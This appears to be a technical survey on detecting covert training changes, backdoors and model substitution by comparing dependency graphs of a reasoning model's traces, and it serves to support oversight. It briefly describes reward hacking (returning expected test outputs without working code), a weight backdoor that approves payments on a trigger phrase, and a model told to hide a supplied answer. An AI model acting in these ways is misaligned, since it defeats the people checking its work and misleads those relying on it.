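# Detecting changes in a model's training from the dependency structure of its reasoning traces

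## What the method looks for and why it might work

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Later steps in a trace usually depend on earlier ones. For example, a calculation might use a formula from a few lines back, or a check might go over a previous result. Researchers can draw a trace as a dependency graph, with one node for each step (usually a sentence or clause that serves one purpose) and an arrow from each step to the later steps that rely on it. If training changes how a model organises its steps, comparing these graphs might reveal a change in training that nobody reported.

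Suppose a company has built a product on a reasoning model, and its supplier sends an update. The company's engineers run their usual tests and get the same scores as before. They can't tell from the scores whether the supplier trained the model further on something undisclosed, or even whether it is the same model. But they still have the old version to use as a reference model, so they can give both versions the same problems many times and compare how the steps in their reasoning depend on one another.

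The engineers would build graphs from both sets of traces and measure how much ordinary, announced training changes such graphs. They would test whether the difference between the two sets is bigger than chance would produce. If it is, they would compare its pattern with the one expected from each suspected cause, and then try to rule out harmless explanations such as a new system prompt.

### The changes under suspicion

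Developers mostly shape reasoning in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example texts. For reasoning models, these are often traces written by another model, and learning from another model's outputs is called distillation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and training makes outputs that earn higher rewards more likely. On mathematics problems, the reward often depends only on whether the final answer is correct. SFT trains the model on every sentence of a trace, whereas a reward based on the final answer doesn't directly reward the steps before it, so the model can drift towards any way of working that gets the reward.

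In reward hacking, a model earns its reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might learn to recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs without writing a function that works. Covert fine-tuning is further training that the person relying on the model isn't told about, as when a supplier trains on a competitor's traces and ships the result under the old version name. Tampering is unauthorised alteration of a model or its traces. An intruder might edit the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that a chosen phrase makes it approve a payment, or an intermediary might cut the doubtful passages out of a trace before anyone reads it. In model substitution, someone serves a different model from the one named, as when a reseller bills for a large model but sends a third of the requests to a small one.

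Substitution is sometimes disclosed. Anthropic screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered some of the flagged ones. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations found that they could not fully evaluate the model, partly for this reason. Although the routing was public knowledge, a tester who had not heard of it would have seen much the same thing as a customer of the dishonest reseller.

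We shouldn't expect each of the four cases to have a distinct signature. Reward hacking concerns how a model does its tasks, so it could plausibly show in the steps. Covert fine-tuning differs from disclosed fine-tuning only in whether the supplier mentions it. The same training on the same data gives the same model either way, so the two can't be distinguished from a graph. At best, a graph could show more change than the supplier's account explains. Cutting lines from a trace doesn't change the weights, and substitution may involve no new training.

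### What dependencies could add to length and accuracy

One problem given to a reasoning model in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Here are two made-up traces for it, each five steps and 31 words long.

| Step | Trace that derives the answer | Relies on | Trace that only states it | Relies on |
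|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The number has five base-16 digits. | the problem | The question involves two number bases. | the problem |
| 2 | Each digit takes four bits, making 20. | step 1 | Base 16 is common in computer science. | nothing |
| 3 | The leading 6 is 0110 in binary. | the problem | Base 2 uses only zeros and ones. | nothing |
| 4 | Its first zero drops out, leaving 19. | steps 2 and 3 | Converting between the two bases is routine. | step 1 |
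| 5 | The answer is 19. | step 4 | The answer is 19. | nothing |

Accuracy scores and word counts don't distinguish these two traces, but their graphs do. The left graph has a path from the problem to the answer, while in the right one no earlier step leads to the answer. The arrows here record a reader's judgement. Arrows can also record only the order of the steps, or the measured effect of removing one. The right-hand trace doesn't prove that the model cheated. It might have memorised the answer, found it in a leaked file, or worked it out without writing down the steps. One such trace is weak evidence of a change in training, but the evidence is stronger if a model starts producing many of them after an update, on problems it used to work through.

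Accuracy can also rise while a model gets worse in other ways. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) lists faults of long traces found in earlier studies. One is a loss of diversity, in which a model gets better at answering on the first try but becomes less likely to succeed at least once in several tries. Others are overthinking trivial problems and dropping a line of thought too early. A test that records one final answer per problem would miss most of these faults.

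Real traces are less clear-cut than the table. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) sorts the connections in its graphs into plain progression, branching (one step feeds several) and merging (several steps feed one). Merging was relatively rare, and most traces ran in a line with an occasional branch. This makes changes harder to detect, because the arrows in a nearly straight graph add little information beyond the order of the sentences. Any extra signal is probably in the few branches and merges in each trace, so an investigator would need many traces to measure it. Labels on the steps and arrows help somewhat. *ReasoningFlow* (2025) uses eight kinds of step and fourteen kinds of arrow, enough for verification, backtracking and proof by contradiction to be recognisable as patterns in a graph.

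### The assumption underneath

The method assumes that training changes how a model organises its steps, and that the written trace reflects at least some of that organisation. Either assumption could be wrong.

The second part has some direct support. Bogdan and Macar's group took ten hard mathematics problems and one model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, and collected one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept the reruns in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning, and compared their final answers with those from the first set. Sentences that set a plan or backed out of a mistake shifted the answers more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. Changing a sentence therefore changed what followed in this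 model, which would be odd if the trace were only a commentary on reasoning finished elsewhere. But the detailed results come from twenty traces, mostly by one fairly small model, so they are weak evidence of how closely a much larger model depends on what it writes.

*LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) studies the same matter through a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph whose arrows never loop back.) Simple linear readouts of the hidden states recovered properties of a dependency graph, including while the model was producing its own reasoning. Strengthening the structure could improve what the model did next. In the paper's interpretation, a written trace is a projection of an underlying structure, and several faithful traces can correspond to one structure.

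One reason to use graphs rather than word counts to detect changes is that a dependency can survive a change of wording. However, a shift in the graphs of the written reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model might have changed how it writes up its reasoning without changing how it reasons.

Bogdan and colleagues offer a hint that training changes the dependency structure at all, which is the first part of the assumption. Their comparison of their distilled model with the base model Qwen-14B suggests that certain attention heads (components that govern which earlier text the model draws on) focus more narrowly on particular earlier sentences in the distilled model. But the difference in training between a reasoning model and a base model is about as large as one could pick. An unannounced update might change the structure far less, and a backdoor that responds to a single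 phrase might not change the traces on ordinary problems at all.

A limited search found no study that measures how often step-dependency graphs reveal a known change in training. The closest is *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which tries to predict the quality of a model's reasoning from the graph alone. Its predictor uses each step's position in the trace, the step's connections to its neighbours, and the type (such as inference or repetition) and strength of each arrow, but none of the words. This is a useful way to isolate structure, but a model can reason just as well after secret training as before it, so predicting quality may not reveal the change. Even accurate predictions of quality would not give the engineers their false-alarm rate, which is how often a test reports a change when no change of the kind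 they are looking for has happened.

Research on fingerprints, which are sets of measurements meant to identify a model or its descendants, is closely related but seeks nearly the opposite property. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning, distillation and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) among the legitimate changes that a good identity signal should survive. Detecting covert fine-tuning requires a measurement that fine-tuning changes. A fingerprint that works very well for proving ownership could therefore be useless to the engineers with the updated model, unless they are worried that it was swapped for a different model.

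### Who can see what

Liu and colleagues divide access into white-box (the verifier has the weights), grey-box (the verifier has some internal information), and black-box (the verifier can only send queries). For reasoning traces, the black-box category is too broad because it covers both an evaluator who receives the whole trace and a customer who receives none of it.

The model's developer is in the best position to use this method. It has the weights, the raw traces and usually checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so it can see how the dependency graphs changed at each stage. It can also do full model diffing, which compares two versions' internals as well as their behaviour to find what training changed. And it can cut a trace at any sentence and let the model continue, as the experiments in *Thought Anchors* required.

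An outside evaluator with raw traces can still build graphs by reading them, and some providers supply the reasoning text. DeepSeek's developer documentation page *Thinking Mode* says its V4 models return their chain of thought in a field separate from the answer. Moonshot AI's *use thinking models* describes the same arrangement for Kimi K3.1 Pro, though it says only that the reasoning "may be returned".

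Even raw text has complications. In thinking mode, DeepSeek's service accepts a temperature setting, which normally controls how random a model's output is, but ignores it. According to the documentation, V4 Pro also runs requests for low reasoning effort at high effort, and this mapping is due to change in August 2026. Such a change could alter the traces considerably without any training.

The leading American providers reveal much less of their models' reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. On Claude Fable 5.2 and the company's other recent models, the thinking text is empty unless the customer asks for a summary, which a different model writes. Prompts that try to elicit the reasoning in the answer may be refused. OpenAI also hides the reasoning text of GPT-6.2 Astra and offers a summary on request. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*,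 which covers Gemini 4 Argon, the service returns only the final output by default, with optional summaries and an encrypted record of the reasoning. Older Gemini models are a partial exception, since Google tells app developers that they can view "the full thinking process" in AI Studio and Vertex AI Studio.

Access to reasoning traces has also narrowed over time. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), written for its Claude customers, states that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return summaries. Anyone comparing the two generations would therefore be comparing full traces with summaries, and would find a large structural change that would not be evidence of a difference in training.

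A graph drawn from a summary may not accurately represent the original reasoning. Anthropic says its summaries keep the key ideas, but they may leave out dead ends or a second check of the arithmetic. A separate model writes the summaries, so an update to that model could change every graph even if the reasoning model stayed the same. The summaries could also hide a real change in the reasoning. Customers cannot experiment on the hidden trace either, because Anthropic's service ignores any text they put into an omitted thinking block.

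A customer who gets no reasoning text is left mostly with a count of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens each response used, and Google provides a similar count. These counts measure length, which was identical for the two traces in the table.

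## Turning reasoning traces into dependency graphs

To build a graph from a trace, an investigator splits the text into steps, labels them, connects them with directed edges and checks the result. The edges are the hardest part, because researchers use them to mean three different things. An order edge records only that one step followed another. A premise edge records a reader's judgement that a step uses, checks or answers an earlier one. A causal edge records that removing or replacing a step changes what the model writes later.

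Here is a made-up trace for a simple problem: if pens cost 2 dollars for three, what do 12 pens cost?

| Step | Text | Kind of step | Premise edges from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sort the pens into groups of three. | planning | the problem only |
| 2 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups. | reasoning | step 1 |
| 3 | 4 × 2 = 8 dollars. | reasoning | step 2 |
| 4 | Check this with the price of one pen. | planning | step 3 |
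| 5 | 12 × 2/3 = 8. | reasoning | steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | The answer is 8 dollars. | conclusion | steps 3 and 5 |

The trace has five order edges, one from each step to the next, and seven premise edges between steps. Five of these premise edges are also order edges, and the other two run from step 3 to steps 5 and 6. The table has no column for causal edges because they depend on the model, and nobody can find them by reading the trace. Most models would probably still answer 8 if someone deleted steps 4 and 5.

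### Splitting the text and labelling the steps

Most researchers start by splitting a trace into sentences. Bogdan and colleagues treat each sentence as a step, since a sentence is more coherent than a single token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several pieces of reasoning. *ReasoningFlow* also splits a sentence when its clauses serve different purposes. For example, it splits "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into a calculation and a plan to verify it.

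*ReasoningFlow* first used language models alone to split the traces. The pieces often failed to match the original text, and some were longer than 10,000 characters. It now splits traces at paragraph breaks by rule, has a language model subdivide the paragraphs, and aligns the pieces with the original text. When the resulting splits differ from human ones, it is nearly always because one divides a sentence that the other leaves whole. The language model over-splits about twice as often as it under-splits. Based on examples, *ReasoningFlow* judges that these differences usually preserve the graph's overall shape.

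A coarser method needs no language model. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* uses rules to split the text and then merge fragments shorter than 100 characters. On traces from one small distilled model, the boundaries agreed with GPT-5 Mini's 91.5% of the time. But the pens trace is only about 150 characters, so this method would reduce it to one or two nodes, and the graph would no longer show steps 4 and 5 as a check.

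The choice of unit can distort a comparison between two versions of a model. If an update makes the model put each equation on its own line, some splitting methods will produce more nodes even though the reasoning hasn't changed. Investigators should choose the splitting method before they look at the results and use it on both sets of traces.

Labelling sentences is easier. Bogdan's group used GPT-4o to sort them into eight kinds. The most common were calculation (32.7%), recalling facts (20.1%), planning (15.5%) and expressing or managing uncertainty (14.0%). They also trained a linear classifier to recognise the kinds from the reasoning model's hidden states, and it reached an average F1 of 0.71. (F1 combines the share of an annotator's labels that are correct with the share of the true labels that it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Someone who has the weights could therefore get rough labels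 with little extra computation. *ReasoningFlow* reports a higher F1 of 0.865 for its best automatic annotator of steps, Gemini 3 Flash, although the two schemes use different labels and different reference annotations.

### Order edges

Order edges are useful for comparing traces only when they are labeled, because all their information is in which kinds of step follow which. Without labels, every six-step trace has the same five order edges. The two traces for the 66666 problem in the previous section also have identical unlabeled order edges, even though only one of them derives its answer.

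A transition matrix summarises this. For each pair of kinds, the investigator counts how often a step of kind *i* comes just before a step of kind *j*, then divides by the number of times anything follows kind *i*:

P(i → j) = count(i, j) ÷ total count of moves out of i

In the pens trace, reasoning follows planning both times, so the entry for planning to reasoning is 1. Reasoning leads once to more reasoning, once to planning and once to the conclusion, so each of those entries is one third. Three moves are far too few for a reliable estimate, but a few hundred long traces contain tens of thousands of moves.

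An investigator can also derive the categories of steps from the data. In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They reduced each step's hidden states to 64 numbers, the largest eigenvalues of a matrix that describes how the hidden dimensions vary together. They then sorted the steps into five groups with k-means clustering and recorded the moves between groups in a transition matrix. For one model's answers to questions about social situations, they read the steps in each group and gave the groups names such as problem framing, option analysis and answer synthesis.

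They add each step's matrix to the sum of all the earlier ones before taking the eigenvalues. Adding a matrix of this type can never lower an eigenvalue, so the eigenvalues grow as the trace goes on. The groups must therefore partly reflect how much text came before a step, which would help explain why the groups tend to appear in a consistent order. A model that only wrote longer traces after an update could appear to enter different states.

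Clustering hidden states usually requires the model's weights. An investigator who has only text could pass both models' traces through a single open model and cluster that model's hidden states, or could use sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* that embeddings mainly reflect similarity of content and cannot by themselves encode order, branching or connection. Li's group adds separate numerical codes to supply that structure. Linking the most similar sentences in the pens trace would probably join steps 3 and 5, which both end in 8, but it would not show that step 5 confirms step 3, because similarity has no direction.

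A step in a trace doesn't always depend on the step just before it. In the 66666 trace that only states its answer, a remark about computer science comes just before a remark about zeros and ones, but neither relies on the other. In the pens trace, the answer relies on step 3, three places earlier. A transition matrix can still show a change in habits, such as a model checking its work less often after a calculation, but it can't show that the model has stopped using its calculations.

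### Premise edges

To draw premise edges, a reader identifies the earlier steps that each step relies on. *ReasoningFlow* has the most developed scheme. It has eight kinds of step: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection and conclusion. Its fourteen kinds of edge fall into four families, which cover inferences from premises, links from plans to actions, comments on earlier steps, and agreement or disagreement between statements. In the pens trace, the edge from step 1 to step 2 is "execute", because step 2 carries out the plan in step 1. The edge from step 2 to step 3 is "infer", and the edge from step 3 to step 4 is "verify". The edge from step 3 to step 5 is "support", because step 5 reaches the same result independently.

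Other reasonable rules would give a different graph. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) defines a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that, together with the problem, are enough for a reader to derive the step, and none of which can be dropped. Under that rule, step 5 has no premises, because the problem supplies all its numbers. Step 6 needs step 3 or step 5 but not both, and the rule doesn't determine which. Comparing the edge counts of two graphs therefore means little unless the same rule produced both.

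People can apply the *ReasoningFlow* scheme consistently. Four of its authors annotated 31 traces by hand, with two working independently on each trace. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.885 for step types and 0.919 for edges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the annotators had helped design the scheme and all worked from the same segmentation, so they could not disagree about where steps begin.

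Hand annotation doesn't scale, because a trace of 144 steps has 10,296 pairs that could be connected. The team therefore automated the work for 1,260 traces from five models, about 248,000 steps in total. An automatic annotator goes through the steps one at a time and picks each step's premises from the earlier steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best annotator for identifying edges, reached an F1 of 0.646 against the human annotations. Its agreement with the human annotators was 0.677, compared with 0.919 among the humans on the same measure.

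The team also had a person correct 30 of the automatic annotations. The edge F1 rose to 0.869 when measured against the corrected versions. But the person started from the machine's graph and may have left doubtful edges in place, and the team expects that annotating from scratch would give a lower score. The 0.646 is the better guide to the accuracy of the annotators they tried. Newer models may do better, and an investigator can test them on the published hand-annotated traces.

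#### What the errors do to a comparison

If a trace has 100 true edges and the annotator draws 100, an F1 of 0.646 means about 65 are right. The other 35 have the wrong endpoints or label, and 35 true edges are missing. Some of these mistakes come from misclassifying a step, since an annotator who labels a conclusion as ordinary reasoning will also tend to mislabel the edges leading into it.

Suppose the engineers with the updated model want to know whether it checks its work more than the old version did. If the annotator finds 65% of the checks in both sets of traces, a real rise from 10 checks per trace to 15 looks like a rise from 6.5 to about 9.8, and the engineers need more traces to detect the change. Annotation errors are more dangerous when their rate differs between versions. Suppose both versions make 10 checks per trace, but the annotator finds 65% of the old version's checks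 and 80% of the new one's because the new one's are worded more plainly. The engineers then count 6.5 checks per trace in the old version and 8 in the new one, and collecting more traces would make them more confident in this false difference.

*ReasoningFlow* reports a small test in which Gemini models and GPT-5.1 each annotated the same DeepSeek-R1 traces on competition mathematics problems. The share of mistaken steps that never fed into a conclusion was nearly the same, at 89.3% and 89.7%. But the share that carried through to a wrong answer was 7.0% with Gemini and 1.1% with GPT-5.1. Changing only the annotator can therefore change a statistic sixfold.

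An annotator can also change partway through a study. Gemini 3.1 Pro's service failed repeatedly on 289 of the 1,260 traces, so the team annotated those entirely with Gemini 3 Flash, whose edge F1 is 0.583. If long traces fail more often and one of the models being compared writes longer traces, the two models' traces will be annotated by different mixes of annotators. The safest procedure is to use one fixed version of one annotator, shuffle the two models' traces together with the model names removed, and hand-check a sample from each model separately. Separate checks matter because a single overall accuracy figure would hide errors that are uneven between the models, which distort the comparison most.

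The annotator's instructions can also distort the graph. Bogdan and colleagues ask the annotator to label each sentence's kind and dependencies, and their prompt includes the line "Make sure there is a path from earlier sentences to the final answer." That line may be sensible for studying how a model reached an answer, but it is a serious problem for detecting changes. An annotator who follows it would invent a path in a trace that merely states its answer, and the difference between the two 66666 traces would disappear. The prompt in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) is safer. It restricts the annotator to direct dependencies, allows a step to have none, and requires a confidence between 0 and 1 for each edge, with edges below 0.3 dropped. An investigator can then check whether a result holds when only high-confidence edges are included.

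Extracting premise edges requires the raw trace but no access to the model. The 1,260 automatic annotations cost about $2,600, or roughly $2 a trace. A small open model is cheaper, and *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* uses one with 8 billion parameters and only five kinds of edge. The cheaper approach may be less accurate. On *ReasoningFlow*'s more detailed scheme, GPT-5 Mini had an edge F1 of only 0.425.

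### Causal edges

Causal edges require an experiment on the model, such as the reruns from just before and just after each sentence in *Thought Anchors* (the authors call this resampling). A sentence's effect on the final answer is its counterfactual importance:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here Sᵢ is the original sentence and A is the final answer when Sᵢ stays in place. Tᵢ is the sentence the model writes instead, and A′ is the answer that follows it. The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ means the two sentences differ in meaning, which the authors define as an embedding similarity below 0.8. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose the model gives the right answer 90% of the time with the sentence and 50% without it, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The importance is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5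 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the sentence made no difference, the importance would be zero.

This formula links a sentence to the answer. To draw an edge between two sentences, the authors compare how often the later one, F, turns up:

importance(Sᵢ → F) = P(F appears | Sᵢ kept) − P(F appears | Sᵢ replaced by something different)

F counts as appearing if the continuation contains a sentence whose embedding similarity to F is at least 0.8. In one trace, the problem was to find how many 4s and 8s a printer needs for a book's page numbers. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39, and a later sentence that added up the 4s lowered the chance of a recheck by 0.22. An edge can therefore be negative, which premise edges can't represent.

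This method would cost about 90 dollars for a typical trace, against two dollars for premise edges. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At 100 continuations per sentence, a typical trace needed about 14,400 continuations. (One set per sentence is enough, because continuing from just after one sentence is the same as continuing from just before the next.) If a typical continuation covers half the trace, that comes to about 30 million output tokens, priced here at the 3 dollars per million that *ReasoningFlow* paid for Gemini 3 Flash.

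Even with 100 continuations, the estimates are noisy. If F appears in half of each set, the difference has a standard error of about 0.07, and the error grows as the filter discards reruns. Some of the effects reported for the page-number trace are only 0.06 to 0.12. With more than 10,000 pairs in a trace, a threshold that wrongly passes 5% of the unconnected pairs could add about 500 false edges. Averages over many pairs are therefore more reliable than individual edges.

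Resampling also limits which problems can be used. Bogdan and colleagues chose ones that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On the pens problem, by contrast, almost any replacement sentence still leads to 8, so every step would have an importance near zero. If the update changed the model's ability, a problem that was moderately difficult for the old version may be easy for the new one. The answer-importance scores for that problem would then fall even if the model organised its reasoning in the same way.

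#### Redundant steps

Traces often contain the same result more than once. In the pens trace, steps 3 and 5 both give 8, so removing either one leaves the other. Testing one step at a time might suggest that neither matters, though removing both could leave the model without an answer to copy. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deleted single steps from real traces or replaced them with filler, and found that the model could still recover the right answer from other steps, even when the altered step was important.

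After an experimenter removes a sentence, the model can also reintroduce its content later in the trace. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures a sentence's resilience, meaning the number of interventions needed before its content stays out of the rest of the trace. It then defines a stricter importance score, based on traces in which the content never returns. This score is closer to what people usually mean by the effect of an idea, but the repeated interventions add to the already large amount of compute required.

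#### Cheaper experiments

An investigator with access to the weights can mask one sentence from the model without changing the text. Bogdan and colleagues suppress all attention to the sentence in every layer and measure how far the model's predicted probabilities shift for each token of the later sentences. This takes about one pass through the model per sentence, or 144 for a typical trace. The main weakness is that the model was never trained on text with a masked sentence, so some of the shift could be a reaction to the unusual input.

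*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) deletes one piece of the trace at a time and records how much less likely each later piece becomes. A linear model turns these changes into a score for each pair of pieces. The number of passes again grows in proportion to the number of pieces. The method doesn't need the model's weights, but it needs the model's log probabilities for text that the investigator supplies, so a customer who receives only finished text can't use it.

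To compare methods, Wei's group removed the pieces that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the later text fell. On grade-school mathematics traces from one 8-billion-parameter model, their method scored 231, a version of attention suppression 196, and the best of several prompted language models 136. The test favours their method somewhat, because the method is fitted to the same quantity that the test measures. The low score for prompting is still informative, because a language model that picks out the important earlier steps in a trace is doing much the same job as a premise annotator. Its choices predicted the reasoning model's behaviour less well than direct experiments did.

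### Whether the measures agree

Bogdan and colleagues compared their two causal measures, suppression and resampling, on the same 20 traces. The measures' rankings of sentence pairs had an average rank correlation of 0.20, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, so the two measures almost certainly capture something in common. The average rose to 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart.

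The two methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including effects that pass through the sentences in between, while suppression aims to measure only the direct effect. In the pens trace, the plan in step 1 affects step 3 through step 2, so resampling could find an edge from step 1 to step 3 where suppression finds none. The higher correlation at short range fits this explanation, because there are fewer sentences in between to carry indirect effects. But even that correlation is only 0.34, and both measures contain error. Running the resampling twice and correlating the two runs would be one way to estimate how much of the disagreement is noise. If the two runs correlated only moderately, a correlation of 0.20 between resampling and another method would be much less surprising.

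The agreement between causal and premise edges looks worse. *ReasoningFlow* used suppression scores to predict its premise edges, for two models on mathematics and science problems. The scores beat random guessing but did no better than linking each step to the few steps just before it. Nearby steps tend to be premises and to have strong effects, so distance could account for most of the apparent agreement.

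To check whether annotation errors caused the mismatch, the authors examined 30 pairs of steps with extremely high suppression scores but no premise edge. Annotation errors explained 23% of them. In the rest, the steps had no premise connection or only an indirect one. The annotator therefore probably didn't cause most of the mismatch, but the suppression scores might be wrong for those remaining pairs. The check covers only the most extreme scores, so it doesn't show how the measures compare across ordinary pairs.

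Liu, Zhang and Lei found much closer agreement using a different calculation. They measured how much each step's premises help to predict it, then how much the remaining earlier text adds once the premises are known. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the remaining text provided 18% of the total predictive help on one mathematics set, 20% on a harder one and 26% on questions that combine several facts. This suggests that the premise edges capture most of the information the model draws on.

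That result has two limitations. The calculation credits the premises first, so if a premise and another step contain the same information, the premise gets all the credit, which could matter a lot in redundant traces. The traces were also short, averaging about 600 tokens on the first mathematics set, and came from instruction-tuned models writing in a stepwise format. In long traces full of false starts, like those in *Thought Anchors*, more of the text could influence the model without serving as a premise.

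The disagreement is therefore probably a mixture of error and real difference, and no published result shows how much of it comes from each. A sentence can affect what a model writes next through its tone, format or topic without being a reason for anything, and it can also be a good reason for a conclusion the model would have reached anyway. In the pens trace, four of the seven premise edges connect to step 4 or step 5, the steps whose removal would probably leave the answer at 8.

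The gap between the two kinds of edge may itself be useful. Liu, Zhang and Lei gave the model an answer in advance, said that an expert considered it correct, and told the model not to mention it. The share of the final answer's dependence that lay outside its stated premises rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on the first mathematics set and from 2.9% to 6.2% on the harder one. Measuring this share requires both a premise graph and a causal graph. However, the shifts are small, and the researchers knew exactly what the model had been told to hide.

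The same study suggests a good final check on any graph-building method, which is to make a known change and see whether the graphs show it. When the researchers told the model to avoid redundant reasoning, the share of its dependence on steps that lead nowhere fell from 36% to 18% on the first mathematics set, and it rose to 49% when they asked the model to elaborate on such steps. The engineers could run the same test on their old version before they look at the update. If their graphs don't show a change that large, they are unlikely to show a subtler one caused by training.

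### Matching the edges to access and budget

| Edges | Access needed | Work for a 144-step trace |
|---|---|---|
| Order, from labels | raw trace | one or two labelling calls |
| Order, from hidden states | raw trace, and any model with readable hidden states | one pass |
| Premise | raw trace | about 144 short annotation calls, or roughly two dollars |
| Causal, by deletion | raw trace, and log probabilities for supplied text | about 144 passes |
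| Causal, by attention suppression | weights | about 144 passes |
| Causal, by resampling | raw trace, and the ability to restart the model mid-trace | about 14,400 continuations |

An outside evaluator with raw traces and a small budget should start with labelled order edges, which are cheap enough to compute for every trace. Premise edges are worth adding if the evaluator wants to know whether a model's conclusions still depend on its earlier reasoning. At *ReasoningFlow*'s average cost, annotating 500 traces from each of two model versions would cost about 2,000 dollars, plus the time to check a sample by hand.

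A developer with the weights can add suppression or deletion on the same traces for little extra money. Resampling is best saved for a few dozen traces on which the cheaper measures have already changed. A shift in both premise and causal edges is stronger evidence than a shift in only one, because an annotator's mistake is unlikely to also appear in an experiment on the model.

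## How known kinds of training change the structure of reasoning

Suppose the supplier tells the engineers that its update included extra RL on mathematics problems, and the engineers find that the new model's graphs differ from the old model's. The difference isn't suspicious by itself, because the announced training could have caused it. To judge whether it did, the engineers need to know in which direction and how far ordinary RL usually moves each statistic.

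Most of the evidence comes from comparing a base model, which has had only its initial training on general text, with a reasoning model built from it. A typical update changes a model much less than that. The models studied are also small by current standards, mostly between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The direction of a shift is therefore more likely than its magnitude to be the same in the engineers' case.

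### RL compared with supervised fine-tuning

*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions of Qwen models at each of three sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters): the base model, one trained with RL, one trained with SFT on traces from DeepSeek-R1, and one trained with SFT followed by RL. Each version gave 256 answers to every problem in three sets of competition mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter versions also attempted programming problems.

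The researchers split the traces into sentences, embedded them, and sorted those from all four versions together into 2,000 clusters. They then merged all of a version's traces for a problem into one graph, in which each node is a cluster and order edges join the nodes. Each node therefore represents a kind of sentence, and the graph describes that version's habits on the problem over many attempts.

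They ranked the nodes of each graph in three ways:

- by visits, the share of all sentences that fall in the node;
- by degree, the number of other nodes it shares an edge with;
- by betweenness, the share of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it.

In each ranking the values fall roughly exponentially, so a straight line fits their logarithms:

log₁₀ X(R) = α − βR + error

Here X(R) is the value of the node at rank R, α is the height of the line, and β is the decay rate. With a hypothetical β of 0.002, a node 500 places below another has a tenth of its value. RL made β about 2.5 times as large, which would shorten that distance to 200 places. SFT cut β to about a third, which would lengthen it to 1,500. After RL, the graph depends more on a few kinds of sentence to connect it, while after SFT many kinds share that role.

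The direction of both shifts stayed the same on the programming problems, with 1,000 or 3,000 clusters, and with a different embedding model. It also held when the researchers thinned the graphs by keeping only each node's 10 or 20 closest connections. (A sentence in the main text garbles this last result, but the appendix clearly reports that RL raised β and SFT lowered it.)

The size of the SFT effect is less certain. SFT made the responses notably longer, and longer traces can contain more rare kinds of sentence. If a ranking kept its shape but stretched over three times as many clusters, β would fall to a third. The prompts also differed, and at the two smaller sizes the SFT models could write up to 16,000 tokens while the base and RL models were limited to 4,096. The comparison between base and RL models at those sizes has fewer confounds because both used the same prompt and limit,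 although RL could still have changed response length within that limit.

The researchers also didn't match the training data, because nearly all the models they used were existing ones. They trained one small model themselves, using a single trace per problem, and β fell again, so the SFT result is less likely to depend on DeepSeek training on several answers to each problem.

RL models used much the same clusters of sentences as the models they were trained from, with similar frequencies, whereas SFT changed the frequencies considerably. An update announced as RL would therefore deserve a closer look if it introduced many new kinds of sentence.

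#### Distinct solutions and small loops

Matsutani and colleagues also grouped whole solutions by how much their text overlapped. RL reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions, and SFT raised the number of distinct correct ones. The fall in distinct wrong solutions partly reflects higher accuracy. A model that goes from 64 correct answers out of 256 to 192 has only 64 wrong answers left to group, so it will probably show fewer distinct errors even if it is as varied as before. RL generally reduced the number of distinct correct solutions too, which is better evidence of narrowing because a model that improves has more correct answers to group. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, RL increased that number.

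Even a large, announced RL run can have almost no visible effect on a particular set of problems. On two of the three mathematics sets, the 14-billion-parameter model that had SFT followed by RL had nearly the same counts of distinct solutions as the SFT model it came from, and it was no more accurate.

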